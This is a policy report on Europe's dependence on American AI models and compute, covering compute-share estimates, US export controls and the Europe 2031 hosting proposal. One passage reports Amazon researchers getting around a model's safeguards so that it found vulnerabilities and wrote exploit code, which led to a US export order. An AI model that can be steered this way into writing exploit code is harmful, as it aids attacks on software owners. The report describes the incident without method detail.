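# Keeping a European say over frontier AI: building computing power, regulating, and the other strategies

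## Europe's dependence on foreign AI models and computing power

Europeans use the most advanced AI models at work, in public offices and at home, but Europe develops almost none of them. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop most of these models, and Chinese companies develop most of the rest. About three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. This dependence became a political matter as governments began to treat AI as a strategic good. The most visible example came in June 2026, when a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to cut off non-American users from its two most capable models, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026). European governments' options depend on which parts of the technology Europe lacks and which it already makes.

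### Training, inference and the layers beneath them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, a status it usually loses within a year. Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of text, images and code through a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing those numbers until the network's output improves. In later stages, the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The developer pays for all of this before the model has any customers. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a joint assessment by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, estimates that training costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

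Inference means running the finished model for its users. A single inference site needs less power than a training site, but each answer takes a little chip time and electricity, so the cost rises with use and continues for as long as the model is in service.

Where a model is trained makes little difference to its users, but where it runs sometimes matters, because factory robots and vehicles need answers within milliseconds and a data centre across the Atlantic may be too slow. Even if Europe built many data centres to run models, it would still depend on whoever trained the models. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run on their own hardware.

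Both activities depend on a long chain of suppliers. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides this chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and distinguishes where a firm has its headquarters from where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, for instance, but Switzerland hosts only one. Neither a company's headquarters nor its work in a country gives that country's government control by itself. Most European countries hold several positions in a few layers, and six broad layers are enough to show this pattern.

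Europe's strongest position in the AI supply chain is in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and the German firm Zeiss makes their optics. Nearly every advanced AI chip requires one of these machines, although ASML relies on an American laser division. Europe buys the chips themselves from abroad. Nvidia, an American company, dominates AI chip design, TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the most advanced processors, and South Korea leads in the fast memory that sits beside them.

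American companies own many of the data centres that use European land and electricity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest of the cloud companies known as hyperscalers, run over 140 very large data centres in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) puts the three companies' share of the European market for cloud services, or computing rented over the internet, at 70%. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to about 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since. The two biggest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

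Europe's main model supplier is the French company Mistral. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American group. Europe has more room to compete in applications, the software that firms and hospitals build on top of models. Bracy (2026) reports in *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session* that Lucilla Sioli, who directs the European Commission's AI Office, named healthcare as a field where Europe has an advantage. But a European application that relies on an American model still stops working if that model becomes unavailable.

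### How much of the world's computing power Europe has

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, together with the data centres that house them. The most often quoted shares of global compute are about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's note, gives nearly the same split, as does The Future Society. These figures appear to come from one database, which Pilz, Rahman and colleagues compiled with the research group Epoch AI in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so their agreement is less corroboration than it seems. Negele and colleagues caution that the database covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers and overrepresents government machines. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese entries as lower bounds.

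Later estimates use other methods, and China's share moves a good deal between them.

| Estimate | What it counts | US | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, early 2025 | Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location | about 75% | about 15% | nearly 5% (EU) |
| Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), end of 2025 | H100-equivalents, by owner | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | – |
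| Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), June 2026 | Gigawatts | – | about 11% | about 5% (with Norway and the UK) |
| Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, October 2026 | Computing power of chips since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% | – |

The estimates differ partly because they use different units. Gigawatts measure the electricity that a data centre can draw. H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, with one unit equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total in January 2026 at more than 15 million. Because Chinese chips do less computation per watt, Europe 2031, a scenario project that favours a much larger European share, puts China's share at 11.5% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents. Simply counting chips also makes China's share look larger. The Taiwanese report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成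 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) gives China 18% of chips but about 10% of computing power.

The 5% figure for China's share excludes chips smuggled into the country in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. Including them would raise China's share to roughly 8%.

Europe's share of AI computing power depends on which countries are counted, but hardly on the unit of measurement, because Europe and the United States buy the same hardware. The RAND Europe assessment and Europe 2031 both draw on the work of Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, but the first cites nearly 5% for the EU and the second 6 to 7% for "Europe". Europe 2031 includes Norway and the UK, which probably explains most of the difference. Its own estimate for this wider Europe in mid-2026 is about 5%, which would put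 the EU alone somewhat lower. The world had some 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026, so 5% is about 1.5 gigawatts.

The total behind all these shares is growing fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, or by 17 to 25% a year. That target covers all data centres, and AI capacity could grow faster than the rest. But if AI capacity grew at close to the target rate, Europe's share of AI computing power would fall even if the EU met its target.

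### Models, capital, energy, talent and adoption

The RAND Europe and Centre for Future Generations assessment covers compute and the other inputs to AI. It reviews about 300 publications and was finished in November 2025, when some of its figures were already old. It is not independent of Europe 2031, since Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker worked on both.

Negele and colleagues judged European model developers to be six to twelve months behind the leaders. They counted three "notable" models from Europe in 2024, leaving out Google DeepMind, against 40 from the United States and 15 from China. (Notable is a looser category than frontier and includes widely cited and widely used models.) The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 50 for the United States in 2025, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea, which came third. The commercial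 gap is far wider than the technical one. OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year by June 2025, while Mistral's was $30 million in 2024.

Europe also lags in AI investment. EU start-ups received about 6% of the more than $35 billion that investors put into AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024. It also has less money that can wait years for a return. EU pension assets equalled 32% of GDP in 2022, compared with 142% in the United States. Private AI investment in 2025 reached $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026), citing the Stanford index. These totals exclude state funding, but China's 30 notable models that year suggest that private capital alone does not determine who gets near the frontier.

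In 2023, industrial electricity cost 158% more in the EU than in the United States. That figure may overstate the present gap because Europe was then still feeling the loss of Russian gas, but Europe still relies on imported fuel. Approval for a new data centre takes about 48 months on average.

Europe trains many AI specialists but loses many of the best. In 2022, about 8% of top AI researchers worked in continental Europe and another 8% in the UK, while American organisations employed a majority. However, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. This gives Europe a chance to keep or recruit more of them, though scholars who don't move to the United States won't necessarily work in Europe.

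Europe appears to lag least in adopting AI. In 2024, 13.5% of EU firms reported using it, ranging from 4% in Romania to 24% in Denmark. A US survey in April 2025 found about 8%, but it covered only use in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. A McKinsey survey, which defined use much more broadly, found 82% in North America and 80% in Europe. Negele and colleagues concluded that Europe was probably somewhat behind, and such surveys can't support a much stronger conclusion. Wide adoption also carries a risk, because a firm that has rebuilt its work around a foreign model has more to lose if the supply stops.

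### What it would mean to have a say

The usual term for what Europe wants here is "sovereignty", which is too broad. The narrower term "agency" means Europe's practical ability to obtain AI models, choose between and replace them, set and enforce rules for them, and bargain over them. A policy can strengthen one of these four abilities and weaken another.

Renting from an American cloud company is the quickest way for a European firm to get good models and the chips to run them, but each system it builds there makes a later switch more expensive. Conversely, a rule that reserved public contracts for European suppliers would help preserve alternatives to American companies, but the public offices it covered would have weaker models for as long as European developers trail.

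Setting rules and building bargaining strength can work against each other. The Future Society notes that when the Commission moved against American companies under its digital competition and platform laws, Washington threatened tariffs and trade retaliation. Hosting computing power that foreign companies need might give Europe something to withhold, but to attract those companies it may have to relax environmental law or accept softer terms on ownership.

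EU institutions and member states share these choices, while the UK, outside the EU, makes its own. The Commission proposes EU law, and on 3 June 2026 it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the legal category that includes frontier models. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating countries, buys and runs public supercomputers. Member states make many of the other decisions, including most of those on energy, building permits and export licences. For example, the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the sale of ASML's most advanced machines to China.

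These bodies have five competing strategies before them. Advocates of a large build-out want Europe to host as much as 15% of the world's AI compute, much of it in data centres that American companies would build and use. The Commission's plan for AI gigafactories would put public money behind a few sites. According to the think tank interface, each would have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 1% of the world total in January 2026. Supporters of European suppliers would use procurement rules and open-weight models to build up alternatives to American suppliers. Those who favour regulation would require companies to follow European rules in order to reach the EU's roughly 440 million consumers. The fifth strategy is to join with allies and use what Europe already supplies, above all lithography machines, to obtain commitments on access.

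## How the United States can withdraw access, and what happened in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. By the end of that evening nobody, including Americans, could use them. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce still has the legal powers it used, and Europeans could also lose access in several other ways.

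### Eighteen days under export control

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic put heavy safeguards on Fable 5 and sold it to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the episode began when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive told the government about the finding, and that officials and Anthropic then held several tense calls. A senior White House official called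 the export controls a last resort. Anthropic considered the finding minor, and later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, late Friday night in Europe. Commerce gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. A company can block users by country fairly easily, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on.

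Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter that exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. These partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce ended the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models before release, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

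Earlier in June, before the order, the European Commission took its main step, proposing a package of measures on semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open source. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, warned then against depending on others for technologies that keep hospitals and energy grids running. National politicians reacted to the order. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. President Macron gave a similar warning, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI.

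The speed of the cut-off is the strongest reason to worry about European dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that Commerce published no criteria, at first exempted no allies, and left most customers without a contractual remedy, because the supplier was obeying the law. Some businesses had built Fable 5 into their daily operations, and their work stopped mid-task. Any countermeasure by European governments would have taken far longer than one evening.

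The episode is much weaker evidence that Washington would cut Europe off on purpose. The order applied equally to all foreigners, and the dispute was with one American company that already had poor relations with the administration. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Some observers therefore read the order as punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous the model was, but neither explanation involves Europe.

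The interruption was also short, and Europeans could fall back on Opus 4.8 or another company's models. But the next one may last longer. American customers lost access too, which probably made the government more willing to settle quickly. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, Commerce could cut off only foreigners, and would then face less pressure at home to restore access. Greenberg Traurig was already advising companies to consider such checks. The partial release of 26 June had a similar effect on a small scale, since selected American organisations regained Mythos 5 while foreign partners waited.

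### How an "is informed" letter works

US export controls normally work through published rules. An exporter checks its product's classification, destination, buyer and intended use, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. The Commerce Department can also send an "is informed" letter, telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular product because the department sees a risk in supplying it. The requirement takes effect as soon as the company is informed. The company may apply for a licence, but until Commerce grants one, the letter has the same effect as a ban.

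The Commerce Department doesn't have to announce such a letter in advance. The letter applies to a single company, so the department need not publish a general rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the system, also exempts export-control decisions from the notice and public comment that American agencies must usually allow before making rules. Under the same exemption, a company can't challenge these decisions in court in the usual way, although it can still argue that the agency exceeded its powers.

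Commerce relied on two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a power in the 2018 Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence where a product might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thought the model's reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using either ground to control access by every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

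The second legal novelty in the June letter was that Commerce treated remote use of a model as a controlled release of technology. A person in Brussels who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, without receiving the model or its code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that this kind of use was not an export. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had gone beyond the statute. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of government measures, lists the order as revoked on 30 June, so the courts may never settle the point. Commerce could make the same argument in a similar letter to OpenAI or Google.

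### Other ways to lose access

The June letter stopped a hosted model, one that a developer or cloud company runs for its customers. Other measures affect chips, data, or computing power that Europeans rent over a network.

| Route | Who decides | How fast | Chips already in Europe | Rented compute | Hosted models | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter about a model | Commerce | Same day | No | No | Yes | No |
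| Chip export licences | Commerce | At once for new shipments | Only for some uses | Yes, for some customers | Indirectly, through chip shortages | No |
| Remote Access Security Act (not yet law) | Commerce | After it makes new rules | Yes, if used remotely | Yes | Probably | Only when run on rented chips |
| Staged release | Developer, sometimes at the government's request | From launch day | No | No | Yes, new models | No |
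| Court order for data | A court | Varies | Data only, if a US provider controls it | Data only | Data only | No, on the user's own hardware |
| Home market served first | Supplier, or Commerce through licence terms | Gradually | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Chip licensing is the oldest way the United States can withdraw access. US rules cover advanced AI chips made abroad as well as at home, because the factories use American technology. Whether a licence is required depends on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that chips for a company with a Chinese parent need a licence even if the site is outside China.

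Licensing nearly affected European buyers too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. Ten of the eighteen were EU members. The other seventeen EU members, including Poland, would have faced caps. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

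Commerce formally rescinded it in November 2026, in a new rule aimed at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on publication, on 19 November, with public comments to follow. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the site will provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 H100 chips, a small cluster by current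 standards. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold.

The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. A European data centre that bought chips for local customers needs an American licence if it later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company. The American government can't switch those chips off, but it can stop the operator from buying more. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that the rule narrows the old position on remote use rather than overturning it.

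For most European operators, the rule means more checks on customers but no loss of supply. It adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. No European country is on the list, but the Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting one other senior official. The Commerce Department also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

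The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use, over a network, of any item under US export jurisdiction. The Secretary would first have to determine that the use could seriously endanger US national security or foreign policy. The item could be anywhere except the user's location. Read literally, the bill would cover a company in Lyon that rents American-designed chips in Frankfurt. The Secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

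The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists it as pending in the Senate, where it went to the Banking Committee. When they announced a Senate version, the sponsors acknowledged that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought Commerce needed a new power. In June, the department assumed it already had that power. The bill would therefore have less effect on what Commerce attempts than on whether its orders survive in court.

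Staged release needs no export order. A developer gives a new model to a few selected customers first, and everyone else waits. Anthropic chose to do this with Mythos 5. On 26 June another American developer did so at the government's request and shared the list of partners with officials. It called the arrangement a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary process for the government to review frontier models before release. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. A European company left off such a list loses nothing it already had, so the delay attracts less attention than a shutdown. But a wait of several months would use up much of a model's short time at the frontier.

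Court orders for data threaten confidentiality more than access. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can make a provider under US jurisdiction hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. The model keeps working, but a ministry that can't accept this risk may have to keep sensitive files off American services and do that work without the model.

A supplier might also serve its home market first when computing power is scarce. European customers would then get slower answers, tighter usage limits or higher prices, perhaps without any announcement. Europe 2031 describes a fictional scenario in which inference is rationed by country, but the US government has already written a preference for American buyers into its chip licences for China. Under a Commerce rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026), licensed sales of certain AI chips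 to China must not divert factory capacity from American customers, and shipments of each product can't exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. Commerce has less opportunity to attach such terms to European sales because most of them currently need no licence.

Downloaded weights are the hardest form of access to withdraw. A European organisation that has a copy and its own chips can keep running the model whatever the US government or the developer decides, but it has no guarantee of getting the next version. China's government can also withhold new versions, and Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future releases, for instance if attackers used a Chinese model against Chinese interests.

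## The case for hosting far more computing power with American partners

On 11 June 2026, the day before the Commerce Department's order, Juijn, van Baarsen and other European AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published *Europe 2031*, a long story about Europe losing access to American AI. It calls for Europe to triple its share of the world's AI computing power by 2031, largely in American-owned data centres, and to get guaranteed access to the best models in return. Many European politicians would call this a surrender of sovereignty. *Europe 2031* argues that Europe will depend on American AI for years whatever it does, and will be safer if American AI companies also depend on Europe.

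Europe 2031's *About* (2026) lists seven authors, among them Daan Juijn of the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank, and Michiel Bakker, who works at MIT and Google DeepMind. Maximilian Negele, who until recently led RAND's research on European frontier AI, is not on that list but defended the project as a co-author in July. The group took no money from the AI industry. Its members describe the story as a plausible future, not a prediction. The dates and figures in the project's fictional part therefore show what the group finds believable and are not evidence that any of it will happen.

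### The story and its five recommendations

The two main characters, a Commission trade official and a German founder in San Francisco, are invented, but the public events up to June 2026 are real. The speculation starts in August 2026. France and Germany soon back a rule that critical public services must use only European cloud and AI by 2032. The following summer, a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model that hacks as well as Claude Mythos. Criminals use it to attack hospitals, universities and regional governments, and the offices that have already dropped their American suppliers pay ransoms because European cyber defences are well behind. The United States and China then both ban the release of frontier weights. The attacks slow, but Europe loses its main alternative to closed American models.

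By 2028, developers want more chips than can be made with ASML's lithography machines. In April 2029, the US government sorts countries into tiers. Most of Europe is in a middle tier of about 100 countries, which together may use at most 25% of any American provider's frontier inference. European customers alone had been using nearly that much, so their allocation roughly halves. The EU considers retaliating, but tariffs on American cloud services would only make scarce inference more expensive, and a vote on other measures fails. By 2031, American companies have bought up struggling European carmakers, the euro is under severe pressure, and Washington demands control of ASML.

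Europe 2031 makes five recommendations for avoiding this:

- Europe should enable massive investment in data centres, energy and semiconductors, partly with American companies.
- Some of its governments should form a small coalition with other middle powers, countries with real weight in AI that host no frontier developer.
- Labour law should move towards the Danish model, in which firms can dismiss staff more easily and the state pays for income support and retraining.
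- Europe should build on its strengths in robotics and industrial AI, screen foreign takeovers of manufacturers, and open industrial data to domestic developers.
- Politicians should offer voters a positive picture of life with AI.

The labour and robotics proposals mostly concern how much Europe earns from AI once it has access. The data centres and the coalition are meant to secure that access, and the data centres are the more unusual of the two.

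### Why a shortage would give hosts leverage

The argument for the data centres has six steps:

1. AI will soon determine much of a country's economic growth and its ability to defend itself.
2. The best models will continue to come from abroad, chiefly from the United States.
3. Demand for computing power will outrun supply.
4. Governments will ration scarce computing power, and the models that run on it, in favour of their own countries.
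5. A region that hosts a large share of the world's computing power is costly to exclude.
6. Europe should therefore offer American companies sites and electricity, and ask for guaranteed access in return.

The authors expect AI to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within years. In their scenario, the American economy grows by 3.8% in 2028 and the European economy by 1.6%, although both use mostly the same models. America grows faster because its companies own the AI businesses, adopt the models more aggressively and reorganise around them faster. So even in their account, access to the models is necessary for growth but far from sufficient.

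On the second step, Juijn says in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that Europe should assume it has, by default, lost the competition in large language models. The funding gap supports his view. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026, while Mistral raised €830 million in its latest round. American developers also use their own models to speed up their research. Even if a European developer stayed eighteen months behind, the gap in what its models can do might still grow, because each month brings more progress than the last.

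The argument depends mostly on computing power becoming scarce, which would make American developers need Europe's customers less and its data centres more. In normal times, an American developer that withdraws from Europe loses many paying customers. During a severe shortage, it could sell the same capacity to Americans on a waiting list, or use it for research, and lose almost nothing. Juijn thinks this would also weaken the AI Act, since American companies accept European rules to keep European customers. A developer short of computing power could replace its European customers within days, but would need years to replace its European data centres. If the shortage never comes, Europe's customers would matter more to American developers than its data centres.

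Negele answers part of this worry in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, a podcast discussion (Jahangir, 2026). He accepts that models may become interchangeable commodities, but argues that computing capacity would still determine how intensively a country can use them. That is a good reason to want capacity nearby, but it shows only that Europe would need computing power, not that Europe could use it to extract concessions.

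Real events only partly support the fourth step. The June order had little to do with scarce chips. A closer precedent came earlier in the year, when Anthropic wanted to give seventy more organisations, many of them European, access to Mythos. According to Juijn and colleagues, the White House objected on security grounds and because more partners would leave less capacity for US government work. This was a form of rationing, but it concerned one unusually restricted model, and a general cap on commercial use by country would go much further.

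Proponents give two reasons why exclusion would be costly. One is that 15 to 20% of the world's computing power would be enough to run models for most European customers. The other, blunter reason comes from Juijn, who says in Schaefer's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (2026) that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned data centres, but only if they stood on European soil. Critics doubt that Washington would give way to such a threat.

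In exchange for guarantees, Europe would mainly offer speed. American companies have money, but opening a data centre a month earlier can be worth billions to a developer racing to release its next model. The story's epilogue, set in 2034, says European governments should have cut permitting from two years to three months in special zones, reused old power stations that still had grid connections, and appointed teams to deal with energy firms and municipalities on the builders' behalf. The proposal acknowledges that this means suspending ordinary rules for one industry, and defends it as a way of protecting Europe's social model everywhere else. It also calls for European jurisdiction and guaranteed access, but doesn't specify who would sign the guarantee or what would happen if an American export order overrode it.

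### From 30 to 373 gigawatts

The 15% target is based on a forecast in Europe 2031 that the world's AI data-centre capacity will grow from 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to about 373 gigawatts by 2031.

| | Start or middle of 2026 | 2031, default | 2031, with the 15% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity | about 30 GW | about 373 GW | about 373 GW |
| Capacity in Europe | about 1.5 GW | about 21 GW | about 56 GW |
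| Europe's share | about 5% | just over 5% | 15% |
| US share | – | just under 70% | about 60% |
| China's share | about 11% | about 15% | about 13.5% |

The world figure is adapted from an April 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, the American group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, that capacity would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. The European authors assume slower growth. Capacity used to multiply by 3.4 each year and now multiplies by about 2.2, and they expect the factor to fall to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because ASML can't build extreme-ultraviolet machines fast enough.

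They then check whether the machines could print that many chips. They assume about 700 machines by 2031, building on an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel. In theory, these could produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. But phones and other products need some of that output, and shortages of memory or advanced packaging could limit the rest. If half the machines' capacity went to AI chips, the limit would be 390 to 430 gigawatts.

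The forecast requires about 343 gigawatts of new capacity, which is within the limit but leaves little room. If AI chips took 40% of the machines' capacity, the limit would be roughly 310 to 350 gigawatts and the forecast would barely be possible. A lower world total would not necessarily hurt the strategy, because the target is a share of that total. Europe would need to build less, and the shortage that gives hosts their leverage would be worse.

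Under business as usual, Europe's AI data centre capacity would already grow about tenfold in five years, from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. These figures come from a database, compiled for the paper, of existing and announced sites of at least 10 megawatts. France would host 37% of the 2031 capacity, and Norway and Germany 9% each. Europe's global share would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall because other regions are building faster.

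That default depends on companies finishing most of what they have announced. The story itself mentions that the cloud company Fluidstack recently dropped a gigawatt-scale project near Paris and that OpenAI pulled back from a large British one. The database also misses unannounced plans and ordinary cloud data centres that do some AI work. The authors argue that these errors partly offset each other. They may, but nobody knows how large each one is. France's share alone is nearly 8 gigawatts, so a few cancellations there would change the total noticeably.

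Reaching 15% would take another 35 gigawatts on top of the default. The authors don't think this would increase the number of AI chips in the world, because manufacturers already produce close to as many as they can. Europe would get chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, mostly to the United States. They see 15% as a step towards a share of computing power that matches Europe's share of the world economy, which they put at about a quarter.

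The timing is a problem for this argument. Large data centres take years to build, so even if Europe had decided in 2026, most of the additional capacity would have opened in 2030 or 2031. In the story, the shortage arrives in May 2028 and rationing begins in April 2029. Half-built sites might give Europe some influence before they open, since American companies would already have invested in them, but Europe would have little extra computing power to bargain with in the years when, according to the argument, it would need leverage most.

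### Indispensability as a policy target

Hosting computing power could give the EU leverage. In *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, Shamir and Negele (2025) advised the Commission to stop pursuing sovereignty in every layer of the supply chain. They proposed "strategic indispensability" instead, meaning that the EU would host infrastructure so important to others that it could negotiate continued access to models and chips.

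Their most practical suggestion was that the EU aim for a share of the world's AI computing power, 10% by 2028 and 15% by 2030, instead of tripling its data-centre capacity. By RAND's projections, that meant about 18 gigawatts in 2028 and 49 in 2030. They based the 15% figure on the EU's share of world output (about 14%), population (6%) and computer science publications (18%). They would also measure progress in computing performance instead of megawatts. The 2028 target already looks out of reach, since the *Europe 2031* database puts Europe's share that year at only 8%, even counting countries outside the EU and assuming most announced projects go ahead.

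Shamir and Negele want to speed up building through special compute zones, which the Centre for Future Generations likens to industrial parks for AI infrastructure. A single authority within EuroHPC would have to decide on each project within a fixed period, such as 120 days. If it missed the deadline, a project that met the technical and environmental standards would be approved automatically. National governments would have to opt in, because they and local authorities are responsible for planning. Operators would get quick permits and partly subsidised power, and in return would have to protect their sites against sabotage and the theft of model weights. The Commission's June package contains a weaker version of these zones.

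Shamir and Negele are more cautious about what hosting can achieve than the later story, *Europe 2031*. They warn that data centres alone won't make Europe independent, since the chips would still be American and much of the profit might leave, as it has in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. They write that chips in Europe come partly under European law but may also be subject to American export rules. Their paper isn't independent support for *Europe 2031*, because Negele worked on both and Juijn commented on the paper. Juijn had also argued for special compute zones in an article with Janků and Kothuri.

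### Private money and national governments

The policy writer Simon Grimm, in *Building liberal compute*, also wants American companies to run their models in Europe, but he expects little from EU institutions. Unlike oil, which a government can buy and store, a data centre makes financial sense only if somebody has committed to using it. American AI developers need enough computing power to fill the largest sites, while European companies such as Siemens and SAP don't. Private investors would carry the risk.

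In *Compute für alle*, Grimm therefore proposes lobbying Berlin, Paris and Oslo before Brussels. National governments can restart power plants, move data centres up the queue for grid connections and speed up permits. They also created some of the obstacles. The EU's energy-efficiency directive only required data centres to report on their energy use, but Germany applied its law to smaller sites and added binding efficiency limits and a requirement to reuse waste heat. The German government is now loosening these rules for AI data centres. It may also base local taxes on a data centre's capital or revenue instead of its small workforce, which would give towns a reason to welcome one.

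The British company Nscale is already taking this approach in Norway, where it is building a 230-megawatt site for OpenAI to use and may add another 290 megawatts. Europe would need more than 100 sites of the full 520 megawatts to reach 56 gigawatts.

Grimm puts more weight than the other authors on how local computing power would help industry. He fears that German robot makers would struggle against Chinese ones if they had to rely on distant data centres. He quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects advanced AI to need factories, machines and human labour all over the world. If several AI companies compete to supply the intelligence, the owners of those factories could keep much of the gain.

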